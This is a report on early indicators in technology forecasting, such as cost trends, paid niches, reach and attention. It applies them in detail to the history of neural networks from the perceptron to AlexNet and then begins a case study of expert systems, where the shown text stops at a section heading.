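# Early signals that separated delayed transformative technologies from dead ends, and what they say about frontier AI

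## What counts as an early signal, and how the cases are judged

Technology forecasters try to predict what a technology will be able to do, when it will arrive and how quickly people will adopt it. This is hardest when the technology's early record is misleading. Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. In 1998 they seemed to be fading, and many researchers had moved to other methods. In 2012, 3D television seemed to be booming, with sales climbing and all the large manufacturers offering sets. Neural networks now underlie every leading AI system, while the last big makers of 3D sets dropped them in 2017. If measurements possible in 1998 or 2012 could have distinguished the two, the same measurements might be of some use in judging the AI of 2026.

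### Delayed successes, stalls and dead ends

A delayed success is a technology that disappointed for at least a decade after its first period of high expectations and later came into wide, important use, as solar panels did. A stall is a technology that stays in use but stops growing or getting cheaper long before it meets its forecasts. Nuclear power is the standard example. A dead end is a technology that makers and users abandoned, such as 3D television, or one that shrank to a niche far below its forecasts.

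All three labels compare a technology with the hopes people once held for it, so a modest product that nobody oversold gets no label. The labels also depend on when they are assigned. Someone sorting technologies in 1970 would have been right to call electric cars a dead end under the definition just given. This report uses the outcomes visible in December 2026, and some of them may change.

### How professional forecasters frame the problem

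*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Research Council report commissioned by two offices of the US Defense Department, advises on how to build a system for spotting such technologies early. Its expert committee called a technology disruptive if it triggers sudden and unexpected effects, even if it has existed for many years before doing so. The committee did not expect exact predictions. Because nobody can know beforehand whether a forecast is accurate, it thought a better test was whether people make better decisions with the forecast than without it. It advised forecasters to choose "signposts", recognisable future events that would signal a change, and "measurements of interest", quantities to follow over time. Forecasters should watch how fast these quantities change and whether that rate is itself speeding up.

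This framing suits a military client, for whom the worse mistake is to overlook what an adversary is about to do. It helps less with the opposite mistake of backing a technology that fails. The National Research Council committee acknowledged that most forecasting approaches have difficulty predicting failures, and could suggest only that forecasters hear a broad range of opinion, including from sceptics. It also said that understanding why initiatives failed can matter as much as understanding the ones that succeeded. An investor, or a government deciding how much weight to give a claim about AI, can make either mistake, so the six cases include technologies that came to little.

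### Seven indicators

In this report, an indicator is something people can measure while a technology is still unproven and that supposedly predicts whether it will succeed. The seven indicators below were compiled for this report from the technology-forecasting literature, where most appear separately and under various names.

Steady improvement means that a cost or performance measure that matters to users improves by a roughly constant percentage each year for a decade or more. A trend that has survived many separate engineering problems will probably survive the next few, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that long-term cost trends across 53 technologies were consistent enough to forecast from. But an average can hide an uneven path, and ten years of apparently steady progress may be two or three jumps, with no assurance of another. M'Hamdi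 and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components and looked closely at 29 capabilities, where 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year.

The limiting input is the resource that holds performance back, and the test is whether it is getting cheaper. If it is, the technology can improve even in years when nobody working on it has a new idea. The National Research Council committee's list of supply factors to monitor includes the price and availability of raw materials and any laws of nature that stand in the way. But forecasters can pick the wrong input, or find that another shortage limits the technology once the first is resolved. An electric car with an excellent battery still needs somewhere to charge, and *Right Tech, Wrong Time* (Kapoor and Adner, 2016) uses charging stations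 to illustrate how a technology can depend on its surroundings.

The parity gap is the distance to the point where the technology beats what people already use, expressed in years at the current rate of improvement. For costs the arithmetic is short. If the new product costs R times as much as the old one, and its cost falls by a fraction d each year, then

years to parity = ln(R) / −ln(1 − d).

A product that costs four times as much as its rival and gets 10% cheaper every year will match the rival's price in about 13 years, assuming the rival's price stays fixed. This matters because, as the National Research Council committee observed, many technologies become disruptive merely by crossing a tipping point in price or performance relative to the incumbent, without any novel engineering. But if the rival also gets 5% cheaper each year, matching its price takes almost 26 years. In *Innovation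 Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor explain why some replacements take decades by looking at both the obstacles around the new technology and how much room remains to improve the old one.

A paid niche exists when some customers pay full price for a technology because nothing else does the job as well. Their money keeps the makers in business while the market is small, and their willingness to pay is better evidence than a survey or a demonstration. In the National Research Council committee's six-stage life cycle, niche markets come fourth, after the search for development funding, where many technologies falter, and before mass adoption. Some technologies never grow beyond their niche. Promoters expected the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, to change how people get about, but it found buyers in policing and security and almost none among ordinary travellers.

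Repeat use means that people who have the technology keep using it. It is the only indicator here without a direct precedent in the forecasting sources. The nearest is the adoption rate, one of the National Research Council committee's early-warning measures, which counts a purchase even if the buyer never uses the product again. Continued use suggests that the benefit outlasts the novelty, but early owners tend to be enthusiasts and may keep using something the average buyer would abandon.

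A technology has reach when the same method works on new tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each one. Every extra task spreads the cost of development and gives the technology another chance to find a paying use. The National Research Council committee classes such technologies, including the transistor, as "enablers." *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (Yousef, Ye and Cheng, 2026) measures a narrower form of reach in American patents by counting the later inventions that reuse a new combination of technology classes. Reach is a misleading signal when a method can attempt many tasks but does none of them well enough for anyone to rely on it.

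Last comes attention: press coverage, forecasts and investment. These are widely watched, and they are on the list to test whether they carry any information. They might, since investors sometimes know things that outsiders do not, and since money buys research whatever the reasons for spending it. The National Research Council committee called the flow of money an important leading indicator and proposed software that would monitor online "buzz". Yet cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, got immediate worldwide publicity and proved unworkable. Neglect can mislead as well, because a community of experts may write off a technology on the strength of an early judgement or a slow start. (The "hype cycle", a popular curve of inflated hope, disappointment and recovery, is a theory about attention.)

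### The checkpoint

Each technology is judged as of a fixed year, its checkpoint, and only facts published by then count as signals. The checkpoints are 1998 for neural networks, 1990 for expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), 2012 for 3D television, 1980 for solar and nuclear power, 1996 for electric cars and 1969 for supersonic airliners. A cost series compiled decades later may show what happened, but only the figures already in print by the checkpoint count as signals.

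Farmer and Lafond used a similar but more rigorous method, which forecasters call hindcasting: "We put ourselves in the past, pretend we don't know the future". They took the five most recent yearly changes in a technology's cost, projected the average forward, and compared the projection with what came next. They repeated this for every starting year and forecast length their data allowed, up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

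Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

In the second bracket, the first term comes from accumulating shocks and the other from estimating the average rate from a short record. When that record has only five yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. At an early checkpoint in a technology's life, a wide range of futures is therefore still possible, even where the trend looks clear.

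Most of the seven indicators have no long numerical series, so nobody could score the six cases by formula. Each case section instead ends with a reading for each indicator. A reading is favourable, unfavourable or, when nothing published by the checkpoint settles the question, missing.

The choice of year is a weak point. Anyone who picks a checkpoint for a past technology already knows how it turned out, and a different year can change the readings. For example, 3D television would have been easy to judge by 2016, when manufacturers were already leaving the market.

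### Hindsight and survivorship

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe that they could have seen it coming. The checkpoint rule prevents its crudest form, the use of facts that nobody had at the time, but not a subtler one. The literature of 1998 contained many true statements about neural networks, and a writer who knows the outcome will be drawn to the few that later mattered.

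Gracia's firm has built software that looks for research topics about to grow. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) opens with a test on old medical literature, in which the software dated the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, 29 months before American regulators approved it. But Gracia cautions that a famous case analysed afterwards "demonstrates nothing", and other ways of dating the rise shrink the lead to seven months. Gracia also measured how much choosing methods after seeing the scores improves the results. On an earlier version of the benchmark, which counted a topic once for each year it was picked, the best combination of methods chosen this way made 88 picks that turned out to be fast growers, while the same procedure run without seeing the scores made 82. The gap is small, but the test had fixed rules, and a historian choosing examples has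 far more freedom.

Survivorship bias arises instead because the record omits some outcomes. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), a study of 2,062 public investment projects, points out that a project that never went ahead has no final cost, so it cannot appear in a database of cost overruns, however good or bad its estimates were. Abandoned technologies are missing for much the same reason, since they seldom last long enough to leave a decade of prices. Researchers also remove cases on purpose. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. That was reasonable because they wanted to learn how predictable improvement is where it occurs, but the remaining 53 technologies cannot show how often a promising technology fails to improve.

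For the same reason a list of famous successes cannot validate an indicator. Suppose that nine in ten successful technologies had a paid niche early on. That sounds impressive until somebody counts the failures. If three failures in ten had a niche too, and one candidate in seventy succeeds, then finding a niche raises a technology's chance of success from one in seventy to one in twenty-four. If nine failures in ten had one, it raises the chance by nothing. The nine-in-ten figure, which is all that a list of successes can supply, is the same in both situations. (One in seventy is borrowed from Gracia, who found that about that share of medical research topics tripled their yearly output within three years and reached a hundred papers. The share for technologies is anyone's guess.)

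The choice of comparison group matters nearly as much. When Gracia picked 120 topics at random from all those tracked, an average of 1.8 were fast growers. When the 120 came only from topics that the software had already judged eligible, the average was 26.7. A method that found 27 fast growers would far exceed the first average but barely beat the second. The fair comparison for neural networks in 1998 is likewise with other technologies that had once drawn serious money and hope, many of which have left little trace.

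Six well-known cases can show that an indicator is fallible, but not how often it is right. One dead end with a favourable reading shows that the indicator does not guarantee success, and one delayed success with an unfavourable reading shows that success does not require it. Larger samples can measure an indicator's accuracy, provided that researchers also compare it with a trivial predictor. Yousef and colleagues sorted 201,710 new patent combinations by how inventors reused them over the following two decades, then tried to predict each combination's group from seven features visible in the first year. The prediction scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calendar year alone scored 0.874, so nearly all of the apparent predictive power came from knowing when a combination appeared.

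M'Hamdi and Jeong had a similar result when they extended their study to 204 capabilities. They added twenty measures of the surrounding market, such as competition among manufacturers, to four drawn from each capability's own history, and the forecasts got no better. Tests of this kind are uncommon. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extrapolate trends, examined the full text of 327 articles and found only 25 that described their technique clearly, stated their data and checked their forecasts against held-back observations.

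## Neural networks, 1957 to 2012: a delayed success

Neural networks learn from examples, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that people write. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks in the late 1960s, returned to them in the mid-1980s and began to leave again in the late 1990s. They had respectable reasons both times they left. The checkpoint for this case is 1998, when the second departure was beginning and some of the best evidence for neural networks was published.

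### How a network learns, and what one layer cannot compute

The basic component, or unit, takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, the output is

1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusts the weights and the threshold. A researcher presents an example with a known answer and compares the unit's output with that answer. If the unit stays off when it should have switched on, the training rule slightly raises the weight of every active input and lowers the threshold. If the unit switches on wrongly, the rule does the reverse. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, began developing his "perceptron" on this principle in 1957. He later proved that the rule needs only a finite number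 of corrections to classify every training example correctly, provided that some setting of the weights and threshold can do so.

Sometimes no setting does. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the unit must switch on if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The four cases impose four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
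- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The two middle conditions imply w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ exceeds θ, which contradicts the last condition. Training can go on for ever without finding weights that work.

A second layer solves the problem. Unit A switches on when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1, and unit B switches on when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit that switches on when A − B > 0.5 then computes XOR. Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers would help but had no good way to train them. The perceptron rule can correct a unit only when that unit's right answer is known, and a training example gives the right answer only for the final unit.

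### The perceptron dispute

Rosenblatt's sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington in 1958. According to the *New York Times* account reproduced in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a $2 million IBM computer simulating the perceptron was shown squares placed at random on the left or right of a field. After thirty or forty squares it had learned to tell the two positions apart, and in 100 trials it got 97 right. Rosenblatt told reporters that later models would recognise people and call out their names, and that with one more difficult step they would translate speech from one language into another.

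Olazaran points out that the machine had not recognised any squares. It responded to how much one image overlapped another, and it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared on either side at random. A careful newspaper reader could therefore have seen in 1958 how far the promises exceeded what had been measured. Rosenblatt encouraged those promises, writing in the laboratory's own journal that "We are now about to witness the birth of such a machine" (Rosenblatt, 1958), meaning one that would perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. Rosenblatt (1962) compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but conceded that the early reports had lacked mathematical rigour.

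The leading critic was Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt in New York. Minsky worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and favoured symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them with rules. Around 1963 he and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. Funding was part of the motive, and Papert later wrote that it was being wasted, along with research energy, on misleading attempts to apply networks. Their book, *Perceptrons* (1969), proved among other things that a single-layer perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected if each of its detectors sees only a limited part of the image. Judging parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even) requires at least one detector that sees the whole image, and XOR is the smallest case of parity.

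Minsky and Papert had no proof about networks with several layers, only what they called an intuitive judgement that the extension would be sterile. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, attacked this point in a 1970 review. He wrote that enthusiasts did not regard the single-layer machine as a typical perceptron, and that the potential of the richer designs was still mostly unexplored. Few people took notice of his review.

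*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) treats the story that a mathematical proof killed the field as the victors' version, and attributes that version to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with money and authority to distribute. Olazaran adds that researchers rewrote the story when networks revived in the late 1980s. The dates support his account. The group at Stanford Research Institute gave up networks in 1966 when its funding ran out, three years before the proofs appeared in *Perceptrons*. Bernard Widrow, who led another group, had also moved on, and thought the proofs had little bearing on the more sophisticated machines his group had built.

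Rosenblatt had been failing to attract more money since well before the book appeared, according to Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the Office of Naval Research. That office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, and Rosenblatt never persuaded the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which could offer millions, to fund him. A Cornell colleague, however, remembered funding of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which ended after Congress required military research to show direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

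Olazaran is right that the limits of single-layer networks did not logically justify rejecting all neural networks. But his interviews contain a simpler explanation for the rejection. Marshall Yovits, who had funded and defended Rosenblatt, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. He said Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period; the means of implementation were not there". Yovits said this in 1989, after neural networks had revived, so it cannot count as a signal available in the 1960s.

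Symbolic AI also got publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. One of the researchers whose robot appeared in the piece told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish and had brought the group useful notoriety.

### The first AI winter

Historians call the periods when funding for AI collapsed "AI winters". The first began in the mid-1960s for neural networks, several years before it reached the rest of the field. In Britain the decisive document was a survey by the mathematician James Lighthill, written in July 1972 after two months of reading and correspondence and published in 1973. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the AI research in Britain, wanted an outsider's opinion. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) draws on *What is science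 for?* (Agar, 2020) to question how independent the survey was, because the council had given Lighthill a strong steer about what it expected. There is less doubt that the survey soon caused funding for basic AI research in Britain to dry up.

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, criticized robots and general-purpose problem solvers most harshly. He treated neural networks fairly gently, as speculative models of the brain that were useful when their makers took the biological facts seriously. But he was pessimistic about character recognition, their natural application. He wrote that even printed characters had proved surprisingly hard for machines to recognize, and that recognizing handwritten ones appeared "completely out of reach".

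Lighthill also had a theory about why progress had stopped. The number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows explosively with the amount of knowledge, which he called the combinatorial explosion. In automatic theorem proving, he reported, this growth quickly cancelled any benefit from faster computers. If the same was true elsewhere, falling computer prices gave no reason to expect progress. Lighthill was describing programs that search through combinations, which a network of fixed size does not do, but in 1972 nobody could show a network that benefited much from more computation.

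The second winter started in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed, and it affected neural networks less directly. A new training method had just revived them, and they were attracting researchers while symbolic AI was losing money and prestige. Neural networks declined about ten years later, for different reasons.

### Backpropagation and the reading of cheques

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the new method, backpropagation, in 1986. It replaces the on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. It then works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed. Every weight w then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error E:

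w ← w − ε × ∂E/∂w,

where ε sets the size of the step. The idea was not entirely new. According to LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, engineers had described it in the control theory literature of the early 1960s, so the missing piece of the perceptron dispute already existed in a neighbouring discipline while the dispute was going on.

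LeCun and colleagues, working at AT&T, applied the method to handwriting. Their convolutional networks scanned every part of an image with the same small set of weights, so a stroke learned in one corner could be detected anywhere, and there were far fewer weights to learn. They trained many kinds of program on 60,000 handwritten digits, half written by high-school students and half by Census Bureau employees, and tested them on 10,000 others. These are some of the results, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points.

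| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier (one layer of weights) | 12% |
| Nearest neighbour (finds the most similar stored examples) | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Ordinary network, two hidden layers | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1, a convolutional network suited to 1989 computers | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine, standard form | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine, best versions | 1.0%, then 0.8% |
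| LeNet-5, a larger convolutional network | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 with extra, artificially distorted examples | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

LeNet-5 became the core of a commercial cheque reader developed at AT&T. Banks had decided that automatic reading would pay once a machine could read half of all cheques correctly with no more than 1% errors, leaving the rest to human clerks. The AT&T system was among the first to meet that condition on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, made errors on 1% and rejected 17%, compared with 68% read correctly by its predecessor at the same error rate. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, installed it in several American banks from June 1996. LeCun and colleagues mostly describe it as reading millions of cheques a day, though in one passage they give the figure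 as millions a month.

Twenty-four years after Lighthill called machine reading of handwriting out of reach, banks were paying for a machine that did it. Their payments are evidence beyond the inventors' own benchmark, although the inventors reported both.

### The case against neural networks in the 1990s

The strongest rival in the table is the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at the same company developed in the early 1990s. It finds the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, and defines it using only the nearest training examples, called support vectors. By 1998 its best version matched LeNet-5's error rate of 0.8%, and there were other arguments in its favour.

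The support vector machine achieved its result with no built-in knowledge of images. LeCun and colleagues noted that it would have done just as well if the pixels of every digit had been shuffled in the same way, which would have ruined a convolutional network's performance. An ordinary two-layer network, which also had no built-in knowledge of images, had an error rate of 3.05%, more than twice that of the standard support vector machine. A sceptic could fairly attribute LeNet-5's success to its designers, who had worked out by hand which connections the task needed. Human design had also helped the network with 300 hidden units, whose error fell from 4.7% to 1.6% when slanted digits were straightened beforehand.

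Support vector machines were also easier to trust. Training one is an optimisation problem with a single best solution that a standard procedure can find, and Vapnik's theory linked the width of the gap between classes to the expected error on new examples. Neural networks had nothing comparable. LeCun and colleagues called it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many adjustable weights made so few errors on new digits. They also had to choose the number of layers, the connections and the step size themselves, and they used five different step sizes during LeNet-5's twenty passes over the data.

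LeCun and colleagues replied that the networks needed less computation. The standard support vector machine used about 14 million multiply-and-add operations to recognise one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. But a streamlined version had already reduced that to 650,000, only about 60% more than LeNet-5, at 1.1% error. The case for the networks' advantage then rested on their forecast that it would become more striking as training databases grew.

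In 1998 a bank had good grounds to buy a neural network product, but a young researcher had equally good grounds to work on support vector machines instead, and many did. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt recalled in 2003 that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s and had then fallen out of favour. In 2000 the organisers of the field's main conference, which had been founded around neural networks, observed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

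### Computation as the limiting input

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI had been short of computing power all along. He plotted how much computation $1,000 had bought since 1900. That amount rose about a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. Capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and apparently every twelve months by the late 1990s.

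Yet for thirty years this barely increased the computing power available to each AI program. Moravec estimated that the computers available to a typical AI program ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) in 1960 and still did in 1990. The price of such a machine fell from a few million dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 in 1990. But budgets had shrunk and research groups had multiplied, so the field bought more machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. A falling price is therefore a weaker signal than it looks, because the cheaper input also has to reach the people who need it.

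Moravec then estimated how much computing power would be enough. The human retina seems to detect edges or movement at a million points about ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. If the trend of the time continued, home computers would reach that level before 2030.

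Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million is a factor of 200,000, or about 17.6 doublings, so the forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. One doubling a year reaches the target in 2016, one every eighteen months in 2024, and one every two years in 2033. In 2022, a graphics card for home computers that cost about $1,600 could perform some 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Those operations are simpler than the general-purpose instructions Moravec was counting, but the hardware forecast was about right.

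Moravec's earlier forecasts had been too optimistic. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) concluded that a millionfold gap between computers and brains could close within ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) lists his later revisions. His estimate of the computation a brain requires rose from one trillion operations a second in 1974 to ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, and his forecast date moved later as well. The price curve was reliable throughout, but the amount of computation needed was guesswork, as was the assumption that governments would spend on AI as they had on the Apollo programme.

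Many of Moravec's colleagues rejected the premise. He remembered that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, believed existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper. He argued that if the typical researcher's computer set the pace, it would make sense to give a few people supercomputers and dismiss everyone else. Moravec's evidence could not settle these questions because it consisted mainly of examples he had picked himself, such as the computing power a vision program needed to follow a road. The evidence also didn't favour neural networks in particular. His most impressive example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, which relied on fast search and a scoring formula that its builders had tuned with grandmasters' help.

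Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, similarly compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

### Could anyone have known that error would fall?

For networks specifically, the best evidence came from LeCun and colleagues, who trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits and found that error fell as the training set grew. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies cut error further, from 0.95% to 0.8%. Error also fell as networks grew, from 1.7% for LeNet-1, with about 2,600 adjustable weights, to 1.1% for LeNet-4, with about 17,000, and 0.95% for LeNet-5, with about 60,000.

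They also cited a theoretical relationship between a program's error on its training examples and its error on new ones:

test error − training error ≈ k × (h / P)^α,

where P is the number of training examples, h measures the capacity of the program, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Doubling the examples cuts the gap by between 29% and 50%. A larger network can fit its examples better but widens the gap, so it pays off only when there is more data to train it on. LeCun and colleagues drew the practical conclusion. As computers improved, larger networks would become feasible, and these would need larger training sets. A network as complex as LeNet-5 would have taken several weeks to train in 1989, on more data than anybody had. In 1998 it took two or three days on a single processor.

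This had therefore been published, with measurements. A reader could have combined those results with Moravec's curve and predicted much larger networks with lower error. But the formula applies to any learning program, including support vector machines, and faster computers would help them too. To predict that networks would win, the reader also had to consider that a support vector machine must store and consult more examples as its training set grows, while a network of fixed size needs the same amount of computation to run however many examples it was trained on. The measurements also came from handwritten digits, where error was already below 1% and a few of the remaining mistakes were on digits ambiguous even to people, and nobody had shown that the same would hold for photographs.

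### ImageNet, 2012

The test on photographs came fourteen years later. ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures from the internet, and in its annual contest programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The best entries of 2010 and 2011 scored 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, and scored 15.3%. The runner-up, which used image features designed by hand, scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

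That 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. A single network scored 18.2%, still far ahead of the other entries. AlexNet was in outline a much larger LeNet-5, with some newer elements, including a simpler unit that trained faster and a technique that switched off units at random during training to prevent memorisation.

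Published details are enough to calculate the increase in computation. LeNet-5 used about 400,000 multiply-and-add operations per digit. Training took about three times as many per digit, because it also sent the error back through the network, and 20 passes over 60,000 digits made 1.2 million presentations. AlexNet used about 700 million operations per picture and made about 90 passes over its data. The table counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Its perceptron figure comes from the research group Epoch AI.

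| Network | Year | Training operations | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1957–58 | about 700,000 | – |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | about 2.9 trillion | 2–3 days |
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 470,000 trillion | 5–6 days |

Over the first forty years, the total computation used in training doubled about every 22 months, roughly in line with ordinary progress in computer chips. Over the next fourteen, it rose about 160,000-fold, doubling about every ten months. Training took only about twice as long, so nearly all of the increase came from faster hardware and from software that made better use of it. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards made for video games, which cost about $500 each. Smithsonian Magazine also credits graphics chips and the internet's supply of data with making such networks useful.

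The chips and the data both came from outside the neural-network community. The games industry paid for the chips, and the data came from photographs people posted online. LeCun and colleagues had foreseen the need for more computation and more data, but nothing published in 1998 indicated how or when both would arrive. Computation has remained central to AI progress since.

### The readings for 1998 and 1973

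| Indicator | 1998 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Missing | Unfavourable |
| Limiting input | Favourable | Missing |
| Parity gap | Missing | Unfavourable |
| Paid niche | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Repeat use | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Reach | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Attention | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |

The signals with the strongest evidence in 1998 were a paid niche and a limiting input. Banks were buying cheque readers, a large proportion of commercial character-recognition systems already used neural networks, and both the price of computation and its effect on error had been published. The evidence for repeat use was about two years of service in banks, as reported by the makers. The evidence on reach was favourable because the same training method worked on digits, the full set of printable characters, words written with an electronic pen and, in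 work by others, speech. However, each task needed a good deal of tailoring, and support vector machines arguably had at least as much reach.

Steady improvement counts as missing because the record was too short. On the same test, error fell from 1.7% for the 1989 design to 0.95% for LeNet-5, about 6% a year, but two results nine years apart give little indication of whether progress was steady. The parity gap had closed for cheques but was unknown for the tasks that would matter later, because no published measurement compared networks with existing methods or with people on ordinary photographs or general language. Strictly speaking, the unfavourable reading for attention is the least secure, because the clearest documentation of the decline dates from 2000 and later, but anyone at the conferences could have seen that people were moving away from neural networks.

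In 1973 there was almost no evidence to offset the unfavourable signals. Minsky and Papert had reviewed the work of perhaps a hundred groups and found the results generally disappointing, with performance deteriorating rapidly as tasks got harder. They were critics of the approach, but the groups themselves were also giving up. No customers depended on neural networks, and Lighthill found that AI methods for pattern recognition could not compete with conventional engineering.

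The obvious obstacle was the lack of a way to train several layers, which had no price to track. Component prices were already falling about a hundredfold per decade, and a bold judge could have counted that as a favourable trend in the limiting input, but Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion gave an additional reason to think that cheaper computers would not help. The judge would have called neural networks a dead end, and the evidence would have supported that for the next thirteen years, until backpropagation caught on. A second look in the mid-1990s could have corrected the mistake, because by then error was falling with more data and the first banks were installing the machines.

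## Expert systems, 1980 to 1995: a commercial boom that faded

In the early 1980s, while neural networks were still out of favour, companies began paying for expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. By 1990, the checkpoint for this case, American companies were using several thousand of them for jobs such as troubleshooting equipment. Firms selling the tools to build them had been through three bad years but expected good ones to follow. Instead, expert systems shrank to a niche far smaller than forecast. That makes them a dead end, although some of their methods are still used in ordinary business software.

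### How a rule-based system works

A rule-based expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules, each in the form IF certain conditions hold, THEN take some action. A separate working memory holds the facts of the case. An interpreter, often called the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts, picks a rule whose conditions all hold, carries out its action, and starts again with the changed facts.

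A toy version that completes orders for computers needs only three rules. (A controller is the circuit board through which a computer uses a disk drive, and it sits in a slot in a cabinet.)

1. IF a disk drive is not connected to a controller, THEN add a controller and connect it.
2. IF a controller has no slot AND some cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the controller there.
3. IF a controller has no slot AND every cabinet is full, THEN add an empty cabinet.

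A customer orders a computer with one disk drive and one full cabinet, but forgets the controller. On the first pass only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller has no slot, so rule 3 applies and the program adds a cabinet. Rule 2 then applies, and the program puts the controller in a free slot. On the fourth pass no rule applies and the program stops. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance, and a different customer order would produce a different sequence.

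If the maker introduces a drive with a built-in controller, somebody can add a fourth rule: IF a disk drive is not connected to a controller AND it is the new model, THEN record it as connected. Rules 1 and 4 now both match the new drive. Some interpreters apply the more specific rule first, so rule 4 records the drive as connected and rule 1 no longer applies. But whoever writes rule 4 has to know that rule 1 exists and how the interpreter chooses between them, which is easy with four rules and much harder with thousands.

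The people who built expert systems called themselves knowledge engineers. They questioned specialists, turned the answers into rules, and then showed the specialists the program's mistakes to find out what they had left unsaid. The simplest approach was to write the program directly in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) thought this suited small bodies of knowledge that did not need frequent changes, but the most famous expert system of the decade was large and changed constantly.

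### XCON and its savings

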